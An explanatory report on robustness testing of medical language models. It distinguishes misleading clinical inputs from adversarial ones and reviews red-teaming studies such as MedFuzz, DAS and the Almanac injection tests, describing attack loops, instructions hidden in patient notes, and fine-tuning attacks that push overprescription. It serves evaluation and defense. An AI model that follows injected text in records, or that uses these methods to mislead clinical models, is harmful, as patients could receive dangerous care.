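# Misleading and adversarial inputs in robustness tests of clinical language models

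## What separates a misleading clinical input from an adversarial one?

Robustness tests of clinical language models, meaning any language models used for medical work, measure whether a model that answers well on clean medical text still does so when the text changes. Misleading inputs imitate the defects of ordinary care, such as patients forgetting things and records going out of date, while testers create adversarial inputs by searching for wording that makes the model fail. Published work often mixes the two.

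Clinical models read messages that patients type, notes that clinicians write, and documents that software retrieves from a record or a library of guidelines. The health coaching agent in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) reads a patient's messages beside dated entries from the medical record, including a 2010 amoxicillin prescription that is no longer active. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), the model was instructed to call for intervention only for current problems, not historical or resolved ones. AI scribes now draft some notes from consultations, and any model that later reads those notes also reads their errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Allergy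 and medication details were the largest group of errors.

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, made to see whether the output changes. *RxEval* (2026), a set of test questions about prescribing, includes a simple one. In 137 cases, one of two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash, had picked a drug that the patient's allergy list ruled out. The researchers reran those questions with the same list repeated just before the answer field, and in 117 of them the model no longer picked any drug on the list. Neither the patient nor the right answer had changed, so most of these errors probably came from the model overlooking an early part of a long prompt. An exam score alone would not have distinguished this oversight from ignorance of which drugs are dangerous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the same reason for perturbing medical exam questions: a final answer does not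 show whether a recommendation would stay the same if the question were reworded without changing its meaning, or if irrelevant context were added.

Robustness here means continuing to perform well when inputs or context change. Health care researchers have used the word more broadly. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight meanings. A model could be robust to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels in its training data, classes with too few examples, the choice of features, the choice and training of the model itself, a move to new populations or sites, or adversarial attacks. Most of the attacks in that literature were on images. Only one study attacked clinical notes, by swapping medical concepts, replacing words and removing adverbs.

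A claim that a model "is robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the type of change tested. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give auditors the rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

### Two definitions that can both apply

The distinction comes from Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, a mostly medical team in Taiwan, who reviewed 33 robustness studies in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026). They define misleading prompts as those that introduce confusing, incomplete or contradictory information into a clinically plausible scenario to test how the model handles clinical uncertainty. They define adversarial prompts as those designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, or to draw out unstable, unsafe or unintended outputs,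 rather than to simulate routine uncertainty.

Both definitions refer to prompts, but defects also reach a model through records and retrieved documents, so the definitions here are slightly wider. A misleading clinical input is an incomplete, contradictory, noisy or false input that could arise in ordinary care without anyone trying to make the model fail. An adversarial input is one that someone wrote or selected to make the model fail.

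An input can be both misleading and adversarial. Whether it is misleading depends on where it could have come from, while whether it is adversarial depends on why somebody made or chose it. For example, a tester who sets out to break a model can write a sentence that a hurried nurse might have typed.

Other authorities draw the line mainly at intent. Balendran and colleagues separate alterations that people generally cause unintentionally from inputs that someone alters on purpose to change a prediction. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause incorrect behaviour, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns naturally occurring changes. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division in its robustness rules for high-risk systems, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults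 and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Defects that need no attacker

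Penicillin allergy records are a good place to look for benign defects because hospitals have audited them and a wrong entry can change a prescription.

The most common complaint is missing data. *Documenting Penicillin Allergy* (Shah, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 232,616 adults, of whom 15.6% had a reported allergy to beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin. Clinicians had described the reaction for only 22.7% of those patients. Without a description, a model reading the entry cannot tell a mild rash from anaphylaxis, which can be fatal. Sometimes the chart omits the allergy itself. At a children's hospital in Perth, only 68.9% of the charts of children with a reported antibiotic allergy identified one, according to Healio's *antibiotic allergies often inaccurately documented in tertiary pediatric hospital setting* (2022).

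Records also conflict with what patients say, and with each other. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a woman who told staff before surgery that she had no allergies, while five documents, from the emergency room record to the anaesthesia record, listed a penicillin allergy. Staff washed the surgical site with Ancef, an antibiotic related to penicillin, and a nurse noticed the allergy entry afterwards.

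Noise changes the wording or format but not the facts. A patient may write "came up in blotches" where a doctor would write "urticaria". *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tests this by rewriting symptoms in everyday language. The format can also do harm. One family doctor in *What are patients’ and healthcare professionals’ views on managing penicillin allergy?* explained that the electronic file has a single field for intolerances, contraindications and allergies, so many entries "are mixed up".

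A patient who states a false belief is sincerely mistaken. Someone who felt sick after taking amoxicillin in childhood may tell every later doctor that they are allergic to penicillin. Over half of reported "allergies" are side effects or intolerances such as nausea, not immune reactions, according to *Strategies for Clarifying Penicillin Allergies When Skin Testing Is Not an Option*.

Unlike all of these, an outdated record can be wrong without anyone having made a mistake. According to the same article, up to 80% of truly allergic patients lose their sensitivity to penicillin after ten years, so an entry from 2005 may have been right when a doctor typed it but be wrong today. In the interviews for *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care*, family doctors in the north of England often suspected that an allergy record was incorrect but were reluctant to change it.

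Most of these wrong labels list an allergy the patient doesn't have, which keeps the patient from getting a better antibiotic. An entry that wrongly rules out a real allergy is more dangerous.

### One false sentence with four possible origins

Suppose a patient has a severe penicillin allergy, but a note in the record contains the sentence "No penicillin allergy." A clinician asks a model that has read the note which antibiotic to give for a chest infection. The false sentence could have got into the note in at least four ways.

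A misleading clinical input may be a copying error. Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, checked 197 patients with a listed penicillin allergy a year after their hospital had changed record systems. They found discrepancies in the allergy lists of 72, and three patients were wrongly labelled as not allergic to penicillin. A search menu can also leave a record wrong. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) concerns staff who type "penicill" into a search box that lists only individual drug names. The only option is penicillamine, a treatment for Wilson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and the penicillin allergy never enters the record. NHS England found 315 relevant incident reports over three years, including one patient who died after receiving a penicillin antibiotic. It also warns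 that record sharing can spread the mistake between care settings.

A misleading input may come from a patient's poor memory, or from a question the patient did not understand. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigated the 2020 death of a woman in her eighties whose penicillin allergy was recorded in her admission papers and on a necklace she wore. Before giving her Augmentin, which contains a penicillin, a nurse asked whether she had any known allergies to medication. The woman, who was very tired, answered that she was not aware of any. The nurse said later that she could not be certain the woman had understood. A scribe program could have recorded the conversation accurately and still put her false answer in the note.

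A patient may lie about an allergy to get amoxicillin, perhaps because the alternative upset their stomach last time. In one sample case in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, a patient reports no allergies and expects an amoxicillin prescription. Software can't tell from such a message whether the patient is honest or lying.

The denial may instead come from a tester who words it 200 different ways, runs the model on each version, and keeps the one that leads the model to recommend amoxicillin. That sentence may be identical to the one the copying error produced.

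The labels "misleading" and "adversarial" conflate four properties of an input: what its author intended, how it was selected, whether it could occur in clinical care, and whether the correct answer stays the same after the change. For this sentence, the four properties are as follows, assuming the rest of the record is identical each time.

| Origin of "No penicillin allergy" | Author's intent | Selection | Could it occur in care? | Correct answer for this patient |
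|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | None | Arises in practice | Yes | Unchanged: avoid penicillin |
| Poor memory | To answer honestly | Arises in practice | Yes | Unchanged: avoid penicillin |
| Patient's lie | To get a drug | Arises in practice | Yes | Unchanged: avoid penicillin |
| Tester's search | To make the model fail | Kept because it worked | Yes | Unchanged: avoid penicillin |

### What each property does

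Intent differs in every row, but the model has no access to it. Apart from random variation between runs, a model responds to the same text in the same way whoever wrote it, so intent cannot explain why the model failed on that sentence. Intent matters afterwards, because an attacker may try another method once a hospital has corrected its menu, while a copying error does not adapt to the correction. Tests against attackers therefore start from a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change.

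A patient who lies is hard to classify. Chang and colleagues accept a false statement as plausible when it stems from faulty recall, a handover mistake or incomplete documentation, but they assume that deceptive intent would not arise in real clinical interactions. That assumption looks too strong, because patients do sometimes deceive their doctors. The AI Act does not settle the question either, but a patient who lies to a hospital's own app is presumably an authorised user, so the lie would fall under the Act's paragraph on errors rather than the one on attacks.

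Inputs designed to trip a model are not necessarily harder than those it would meet in practice. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations containing traps, which were details that scribes tend to mishandle. Of the notes from those consultations, 18.3% contained a verified error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, which had no planted traps. The two sets differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the traps alone.

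The tester's sentence is unusual because the tester selected it for making the model fail. If one variant in 200 led to amoxicillin, the failure rate is 0.5% across all the variants, but it could be 100% in a report that tests only the selected sentence. Neither figure is the rate a clinic would see, because no clinic produces those 200 wordings in equal numbers. The search does show that a failing sentence exists and that a person with 200 attempts can find it, which matters if someone might really make that many.

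Selecting inputs because they break a model is also different from writing them to mislead it. A safety team could search a million genuine notes for the handful that break a model. That set would be adversarial by selection, even though the clinicians who wrote the notes meant no harm. Conversely, a tester can write a single planted falsehood (a false statement placed in an otherwise ordinary clinical text) and run it once without any search. The two are easily blurred, as in Zhao and Yang's description of one of their test conditions, which mentions both false health claims that might be "injected" into a prompt and users who unintentionally carry misinformation into their questions.

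An input is clinically plausible if it could occur in care, which depends on the text and its setting. The sentence here is plausible for all four origins because clinicians write such sentences. The tester's search could easily have produced a string of stray symbols or a hidden instruction to ignore the allergy list, and the table would then contain a "no". But a search doesn't have to produce implausible text, and a tester can restrict it to sentences that a panel of clinicians would accept.

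The last property needs the most care because "the correct answer" can refer to the patient or to the text. For the patient, penicillin is dangerous in every row. A good response to the text depends on what other information the model has. If another entry records anaphylaxis in 2004, the model should point out the conflict and advise against penicillin until someone has checked. If the false sentence is the only information about allergies, recommending amoxicillin may be a reasonable reply to the text, even though it would endanger the patient. A cautious model might suggest asking the patient again, but no model could detect the error from the note, so scoring the amoxicillin reply as a failure of robustness would be unfair.

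A vignette is a short written case used as a test item. There is no patient behind the text, so the tester decides what is true. If the tester replaces "penicillin allergy" with "no penicillin allergy" throughout the case, it describes a different patient, for whom amoxicillin may well be right, and a good model should change its answer. If the tester instead adds the same words beside a true allergy entry, the patient hasn't changed and a good model should keep its original answer.

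At least one recent test with "adversarial" in its title changes the patient being described, so the correct output changes too. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) swapped clinical terms in CT and MRI reports, using a dictionary of 247 radiologist-validated terms, and had six models write summaries for patients from the original and altered versions. Part of the score was whether the summary reflected the swap, so a model that gave the same summary both times would do badly on that measure. In the penicillin example, by contrast, the model should keep giving the same advice against the drug after the false sentence is added.

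## How did adversarial attacks and red teaming enter medical testing?

Medical testers borrowed adversarial examples from computer vision, where researchers altered an image slightly to change a classifier's answer. They also borrowed red teaming, an organised attempt by people or programs to find inputs that make a system fail, which came from the military and spread to language models in 2022. The two traditions used different methods to decide whether an output was wrong, and neither method is easy to apply to clinical text.

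### Altered images

Long before anyone attacked a medical model, spammers fooled classifiers by adding harmless text to their adverts or replacing telltale words. Researchers first formally described such inputs in 2004, according to *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019).

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used its prediction error to search for the smallest change to each image that would make the network assign it a chosen wrong label. For example, they made one network label several altered photographs "ostrich". The search succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see.

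The researchers also compared these changes with random noise. A classifier of handwritten digits was still 51% accurate when noise made the images almost unreadable, but much smaller changes found by search reduced its accuracy to 0%. A model's error rate under random noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on changes found by search.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. That conclusion is still the main reason for running adversarial tests on medical models.

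The image work relied on the assumption that a change too small to see leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to check it. In clinical text, even a small edit can change the correct label, because deleting a single "no" can turn an absent symptom into a present one.

### Medical images and a reason to attack them

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) brought adversarial attacks to medicine in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained three separate classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. On unaltered images, the classifiers were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% accurate, respectively.

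With full access to each model, the researchers added noise that no person would notice and cut accuracy to zero on all three tasks. To simulate an attacker without that access, they built the attack on a separately trained copy and transferred it to the original model. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on the retinal images, 15.1% on the X-rays and 37.9% on the skin images. They also tested a visible patch that an attacker could stick onto any image. A patch optimised on the separate copy cut accuracy below 10% on every task, while a patch taken from an ordinary image of the target class left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. This comparison shows that covering part of the picture did not cause most of the damage.

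Ma and colleagues later found that medical images were significantly easier to attack than natural images, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025).

The more original part of the 2018 work was its argument about motive. American dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida had received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. An insurer might respond by requiring a classifier to confirm that a mole looks malignant before the insurer pays for its removal. A dishonest doctor could then add noise to a photograph of a harmless mole to make the classifier label it malignant. Submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma would be simpler, but the insurer could detect the swap because skin and retinal images are nearly as individual as fingerprints. Adding noise preserves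 those identifying features. If the doctor attacks only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer may be unable to say that the classifier was wrong.

This scenario suggested who might plausibly attack a medical model, although the insurer's classifier was hypothetical. A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. They pointed instead to cruder practices such as upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it delivered.

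Some of the article's cases were not clearly fraudulent. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to submit the billing code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended listing component diseases such as high blood pressure instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but the codes are chosen to influence the insurer's decision. The article also describes a hypothetical doctor who is certain that a patient needs oxycodone and types phrases into the record that will get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

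The article extended adversarial attacks from images to text. In one example, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowers a hypothetical model's estimate of opioid risk from high to low. The article described the image noise as having "near-zero probability of occurring by chance", but any doctor might write "lumbago", so an adversarial text input could look exactly like routine documentation.

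Later research on language models also examined attacks with commercial motives. Some attacks in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) were designed to make models prescribe more ibuprofen or order unnecessary scans.

### The demand for a realistic attacker

Most attack research in 2018 did not consider a realistic attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers that seemed to follow the same rules. The attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. They could not find a real system in which an attacker would need to work within those limits.

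The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Many papers had warned that someone might put subtle marks on a sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the same person could knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They asked researchers who claim a security motive to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which this report calls a threat model, and to base it on at least one real system.

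They also proposed a simple check called the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any model that sometimes makes errors is vulnerable, and a defence that increases errors on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier. In a clinic, a patient who wants amoxicillin could ask a chatbot the same honest-sounding question in several ways and act on the one favourable reply. Routine mistakes therefore matter for security too, and a hospital cannot assume that attackers will send only strange text.

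The billing argument meets this standard better than most because it includes a person, a payment and a reason for the change to be invisible. Its weakness is that upcoding already worked. A fraudster who can type a more expensive code has little need to calculate noise, at least until insurers get better at catching the simpler fraud. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues predicted that escalation.

### Red teaming reaches language models

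Red teaming began in the 1960s, when the American military simulated Soviet moves in Cold War exercises, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Participants took an adversary's point of view to find weaknesses before the adversary did.

In 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues automated red teaming at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. The first half million questions, written without learning from failures, drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained the questioning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every offensive reply. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because training had reinforced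 asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which was effective at drawing offensive replies.

Both runs tested the same chatbot, so the tenfold difference came entirely from how the questions were chosen. A failure rate from a red-teaming exercise can't be interpreted properly without knowing how hard the testers searched for failures.

Perez and colleagues linked their method to adversarial examples, but they wanted natural questions, representative of failures that users might meet, instead of the unintelligible strings that earlier text attacks often produced. Such red-team questions are more realistic, but they may have no original version to compare against, whereas an attack on an image starts from a picture that the model classified correctly. Someone therefore has to judge the answer by itself, which is manageable for insults but much harder for a drug dose that may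 be right for one patient and dangerous for another.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, released 38,961 attacks written by people rather than by a program and tried on models of three sizes. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack successfully, but the three other types of model tested showed no such trend. The researchers published their instructions and statistical methods in detail because they hoped the field would develop shared norms, but medical testers started their own work before any existed.

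### The first medical uses

In *Almanac*, an early medical test, Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023) built a system that looked up medical sources before answering a doctor's question, and compared it with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They defined safety as the system's susceptibility to derailment for "intentional or unintentional harm" and tested the two separately, a distinction that later tests often did not make.

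To test intentional harm, the Almanac study took 25 clinical questions and added instructions meant to divert the model, using five common adversarial prompts. It described how an attacker might hide such an instruction in white text in a patient's note. To test unintentional harm, it randomly removed key words from five vignettes, imitating a health worker who leaves something out. Almanac scored 95% against the adversarial prompts and ChatGPT scored 0%. Both scored 0% when words were missing.

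A combined safety score would have hidden that contrast, though neither number is strong evidence, since five vignettes are very few. Almanac's success was also a side effect of its design. The added instruction made the question less similar to the documents in its library, so the similarity score fell below a cut-off and the system declined to answer. Declining was safe, but a long, rambling question from an honest doctor might trigger the same refusal. The omission test has a different problem, because if the missing word was essential, the right response was to ask for it.

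In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Singhal, Tu and colleagues used the word "adversarial" more loosely when testing Google's medical language model, Med-PaLM 2. They wrote 240 adversarial questions, 58 general and 182 about health equity, to draw out potentially harmful or biased answers. Raters judged the risk of harm to be low in 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers, compared with 79.4% for its predecessor.

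These questions count as adversarial because they were written to expose failures. But the set was fixed and did not adapt to the model's replies, it assumed no particular attacker, and members of the public could ask many such questions in good faith. As in the billing fraud of 2018, the aim was to cause failure, but here no one would profit from it.

### Rewriting exam questions

Other researchers wanted to keep the matched pair from image research, so they needed a way to change medical text without changing the right answer. Exam questions were the obvious choice because they come with an answer key.

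Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, changed only a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. In one question, a woman who takes phenelzine, an antidepressant, develops a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the model correctly answered that her blood pressure was likely to be high. When the researchers replaced the wrong option "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone", the model changed to a wrong answer. They drew on lists of more than 2,300 drug names and 9,800 disease names for their attacks. Because the patient's story stays the same, the answer key remains fairly reliable unless the new option is also right. The test is less realistic, though, because clinicians do not get four options to choose from when they see a patient.

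*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) took its name and approach from fuzzing, a practice in software testing and security in which a tester feeds a program unexpected data until it breaks. It changed the patient stories in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the American medical licensing exam.

MedFuzz targets an assumption that holds in medical exams but not in clinics. Exam writers are not allowed to use a patient's background to steer candidates towards a wrong answer through stereotypes, but real doctors see such details all the time and may type them into a model. MedFuzz adds these details to exam questions and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

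The procedure uses two models. The attacker, GPT-4, receives the correct answer and instructions to add misleading patient characteristics that leave that answer unchanged. The target receives only the rewritten question, with no record of earlier attempts. If the target answers correctly, the attacker receives the target's reasoning and its confidence in each option, analyzes why the attempt failed, and writes a new version with access to all its earlier attempts. The loop ends when the target answers incorrectly or the attacker reaches the limit on attempts.

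In the main example, the target model first correctly diagnoses a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker then adds that his family is poor, he often visits hospital for minor complaints, his parents use herbal remedies and come from a region where haemoglobin C is more common, and a sibling has alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disorder. After these additions, the target's answer changes to haemoglobin C.

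Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* page gives the accuracy of seven models as the number of attempts rises.

| Target model | Original questions | After one attempt | After four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
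| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% |

All of these models are now old, so the table records how models performed in 2024. Its columns still show how strongly a result depends on how many tries the attacker gets. GPT-4 looks fairly steady against one try and much weaker against four.

The drop reflects real errors only to the extent that the correct answers stayed correct, and the evidence that they did is thin. The main safeguard was the instruction to the attacker. For closer study, GPT-4 ranked the successful attacks from one run against GPT-3.5, and the team's physicians reviewed the top ten and selected four. Nobody reports a physician's check of all the rewritten questions. Even the example is debatable, because a family from a region with more haemoglobin C does make that condition more likely, as Ness and colleagues concede. The boy's blood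 film still points to sickle cell disease. Some of the added text is therefore weak evidence mixed with stereotype, and a small shift in a model's confidence is reasonable.

The researchers checked whether the attacks had succeeded by chance. For each selected case, they wrote 30 control versions with similar sentence structure but harmless content. In one, the parents became "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent". If the controls moved the target as much as the attack had, the stereotypes were probably not responsible. The sickle cell case passed this test, with a p-value below 1/30. The next lowest p-value was 0.1, and others were as high as 0.5 and 0.63. Several attacks that looked meaningful may have worked only because the question had become longer or the model's answer had been uncertain from the start.

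When an attack changed the answer of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the model's explanation left out all of the added details in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. A doctor reading one of those explanations would not have learned what had changed the answer.

### Clinicians as the red team

Human red-teaming exercises had no answer key, but they involved people who knew what patients and colleagues actually ask. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), by Crystal Chang (not the Chang of the Taiwanese review), Farah and colleagues, describes the largest early exercise. In it, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested the models with realistic clinical cases, looking for problems of safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the answers.

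The exercise produced 376 unique prompts and 1,504 responses across four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers found 20.1% of the responses inappropriate. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 (25.8%), followed by GPT-4o (20.4%), GPT-4 with internet access (17.8%) and GPT-4 without it (16%). The team tested GPT-4o after the event on the same prompts. Newer versions were not always safer. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 21.5% drew inappropriate responses from later models.

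Participants were trying to find failures, so the 20.1% does not estimate how often ChatGPT failed ordinary users in 2024. It is also far below the rates that automated searches report, probably in part because no program was rewriting each prompt until it worked. Reusing the prompts also affects the comparison between models, because people wrote them while testing the older models and did not tailor them to GPT-4o.

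*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller exercise, a workshop held on 15 August 2024 before the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. Participants with clinical or computational backgrounds looked for realistic clinical prompts that led a model to give a potentially harmful answer. The organisers sorted the vulnerabilities into categories and then ran a replication study across all the models they had provided. The replication was valuable because language models' answers vary from run to run, so a failure seen on the day may not recur. The organisers argued for involving clinicians because developers without medical training may not recognise a dangerous answer.

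Participants in both exercises were trying to cause failures and were asked to write realistic prompts, so many of their prompts are likely to be both misleading and adversarial.

### Automated searches at scale

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) automated red teaming with a framework called DAS (dynamic, automatic and systematic), which covers robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. For the first three, an attacking program adjusts its approach based on the model's replies. The hallucination tests use fixed prompts and an automatic checker, so they may not count as attacks under the definitions used here.

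The robustness test starts with MedQA questions. The 16 models had a median score of 86%, which fell to 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct. For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and gave the attacker up to five rounds to make it fail. The median model failed on 94% of them, and the most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%.

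Five rounds of attack can turn a moderate weakness into an alarming failure rate. If the attack had an independent 43% chance of success in each round, about 94% of the questions would fail by the fifth. This is only an illustration, because the attacker learned from each round and the rounds were therefore not independent.

The attacker could use six tools, and they do quite different things to the correct answer:

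- Two of them leave it alone. One adds irrelevant but authentic-sounding sentences, and the other adds cues that encourage common errors of judgement, such as deference to authority.
- Expanding the list of options from four to eight should also leave it alone, provided that all the new options are wrong.
- Replacing the correct option with "None of the options are correct" means that the model now has to choose that statement.
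- Reversing the question, from the best treatment to treatments that are not the best, changes what the model has to answer. This was the most effective tool on MedQA, with an average failure rate of 60%.
- Changing a vital sign or laboratory value to an impossible number may call for a different response altogether, since a careful doctor would query the number before treating anyone.

The overall rate of 94% combines different weaknesses, such as missing the word "not" and being swayed by irrelevant gossip about a patient. Pan and colleagues say that DAS examines both a model's capacity for failure and its reliability under plausible clinical pressure. The overall rate mainly measures capacity for failure.

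A second test used 192 cases from HealthBench, which has open-ended questions and scoring criteria written by physicians. The attacker picked a criterion that a model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model violate it. It succeeded in an average of 76% of cases against the six best models, using only the irrelevant sentences, the biasing cues and the impossible values. This result is stronger than the first because it does not depend on reversed questions or exam options.

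In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, presented at a workshop in March 2026, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite finding. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios, and the team tested eleven models on a random 690 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for a model called X-BAI. GPT-5 scored 0.979.

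The two results are compatible because the tests share little beyond the label. DAS kept attacking a question until the model failed or the rounds ran out, and it counted failures only on questions the model had initially answered correctly. Feier and colleagues used prepared scenarios and gave partial credit on seven dimensions. The two tests also covered mostly different models.

Feier and colleagues use "adversarial transformations" to mean edits that change the wording or the patient's demographics, leave out context, or introduce conflicting details. They designed these edits to reflect common sources of clinical error. Incomplete or conflicting details are misleading clinical inputs in the sense used here. The scenarios are probably closer to daily care than most of the DAS tools, but the high scores are little evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker.

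The scoring also calls for caution because GPT-5 made the first assessment of every response, including its own. People reviewed about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk items, and found that GPT-5 had tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. The average scores cover the whole set of scenarios, so they do not show how much any particular edit lowered a model's score. All the authors work for one company, John Snow Labs.

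Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Feier and colleagues argue that such failures matter more for patient safety than the average does, which is reasonable for a test of emergency advice. But a single zero out of 690 could be a scoring error or an unlucky run, so someone would need to repeat that scenario before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Is "red teaming" one method?

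Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had raised this problem for AI in general in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024). They surveyed research papers and industry exercises and found that red teaming varied in its purpose, which was often vague, in what was tested, in who did the testing and with what resources, and in what was done with the results. They accepted that red teaming could be a valuable umbrella term, but they thought that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre, a display of safety with little protection behind it.

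The medical examples support the complaint that "red teaming" is a vague term. Feier and colleagues define it as systematic stress-testing with "safety-relevant, challenging prompts", which would also describe a difficult medical exam. Pan and colleagues use it for a program that adapts to each reply.

Defenders of red teaming have mostly responded to criticism by making more modest claims for it. Perez and colleagues had already written in 2022 that nobody should expect their method to find every serious oversight, and that it should complement manual testing. Ness and colleagues say that MedFuzz should never serve as proof that a model is safe, fair or reliable for a particular clinical use. On this view, an exercise succeeds if it finds a fixable failure, which doesn't require a standard definition of red teaming.

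This is a good defence of red teaming as a way to discover problems, but it does not cover the percentages, which readers will compare across studies whether or not the authors intend it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* addresses this more directly by sorting attacks into a taxonomy and separating red teaming from ordinary evaluations of trustworthiness and bias. Under that distinction, much of the 690-scenario test would probably count as ordinary evaluation, and the adaptive part of DAS would still count as red teaming.

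## How closely do published tests resemble clinical work?

Readers cannot tell from a test's name, such as "red teaming" or "evaluation", whether a clinician or patient might ever type its inputs. Chang and colleagues assessed this for 33 published studies and judged only 11 (33%) clinically plausible. That figure depends heavily on one of their rules, which counts a test as implausible if the tester meant to deceive the model. The rule assumes that people do not try to deceive in real clinical interactions, but there is a good deal of evidence that some do.

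### The search and the verdicts

Chang and colleagues registered their protocol in advance. They searched five medical and technical databases and two preprint servers for work dated from January 2023 to 23 September 2025. Two board-certified physicians screened the 5,331 records that remained after duplicates were removed, read 75 articles in full and kept 33. The physicians used software to help choose which records to look at first but made every decision themselves, and a senior specialist was available to settle disagreements.

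To qualify, a study had to test a language model's robustness in a medical context, report results and have something to compare them with. The reviewers left out tests that involved only summarisation, such as writing discharge summaries, so their findings do not extend to AI scribes. The 33 studies also do not include Almanac or the exercise in which 80 clinicians and technical professionals questioned ChatGPT, so the percentages describe a sample of the field.

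Six of the studies are from 2024, 27 are from the first nine months of 2025, and none is from 2023. Nearly all of them tested the model with a single prompt, whereas a real diagnosis develops over several exchanges as new information arrives.

The physicians sorted the studies by method and found misleading prompts in 49% and adversarial prompts in 39%. Twelve percent varied the clinical context to see whether the answers stayed consistent, and 6% removed parts of a prompt (ablation). Some studies used two methods.

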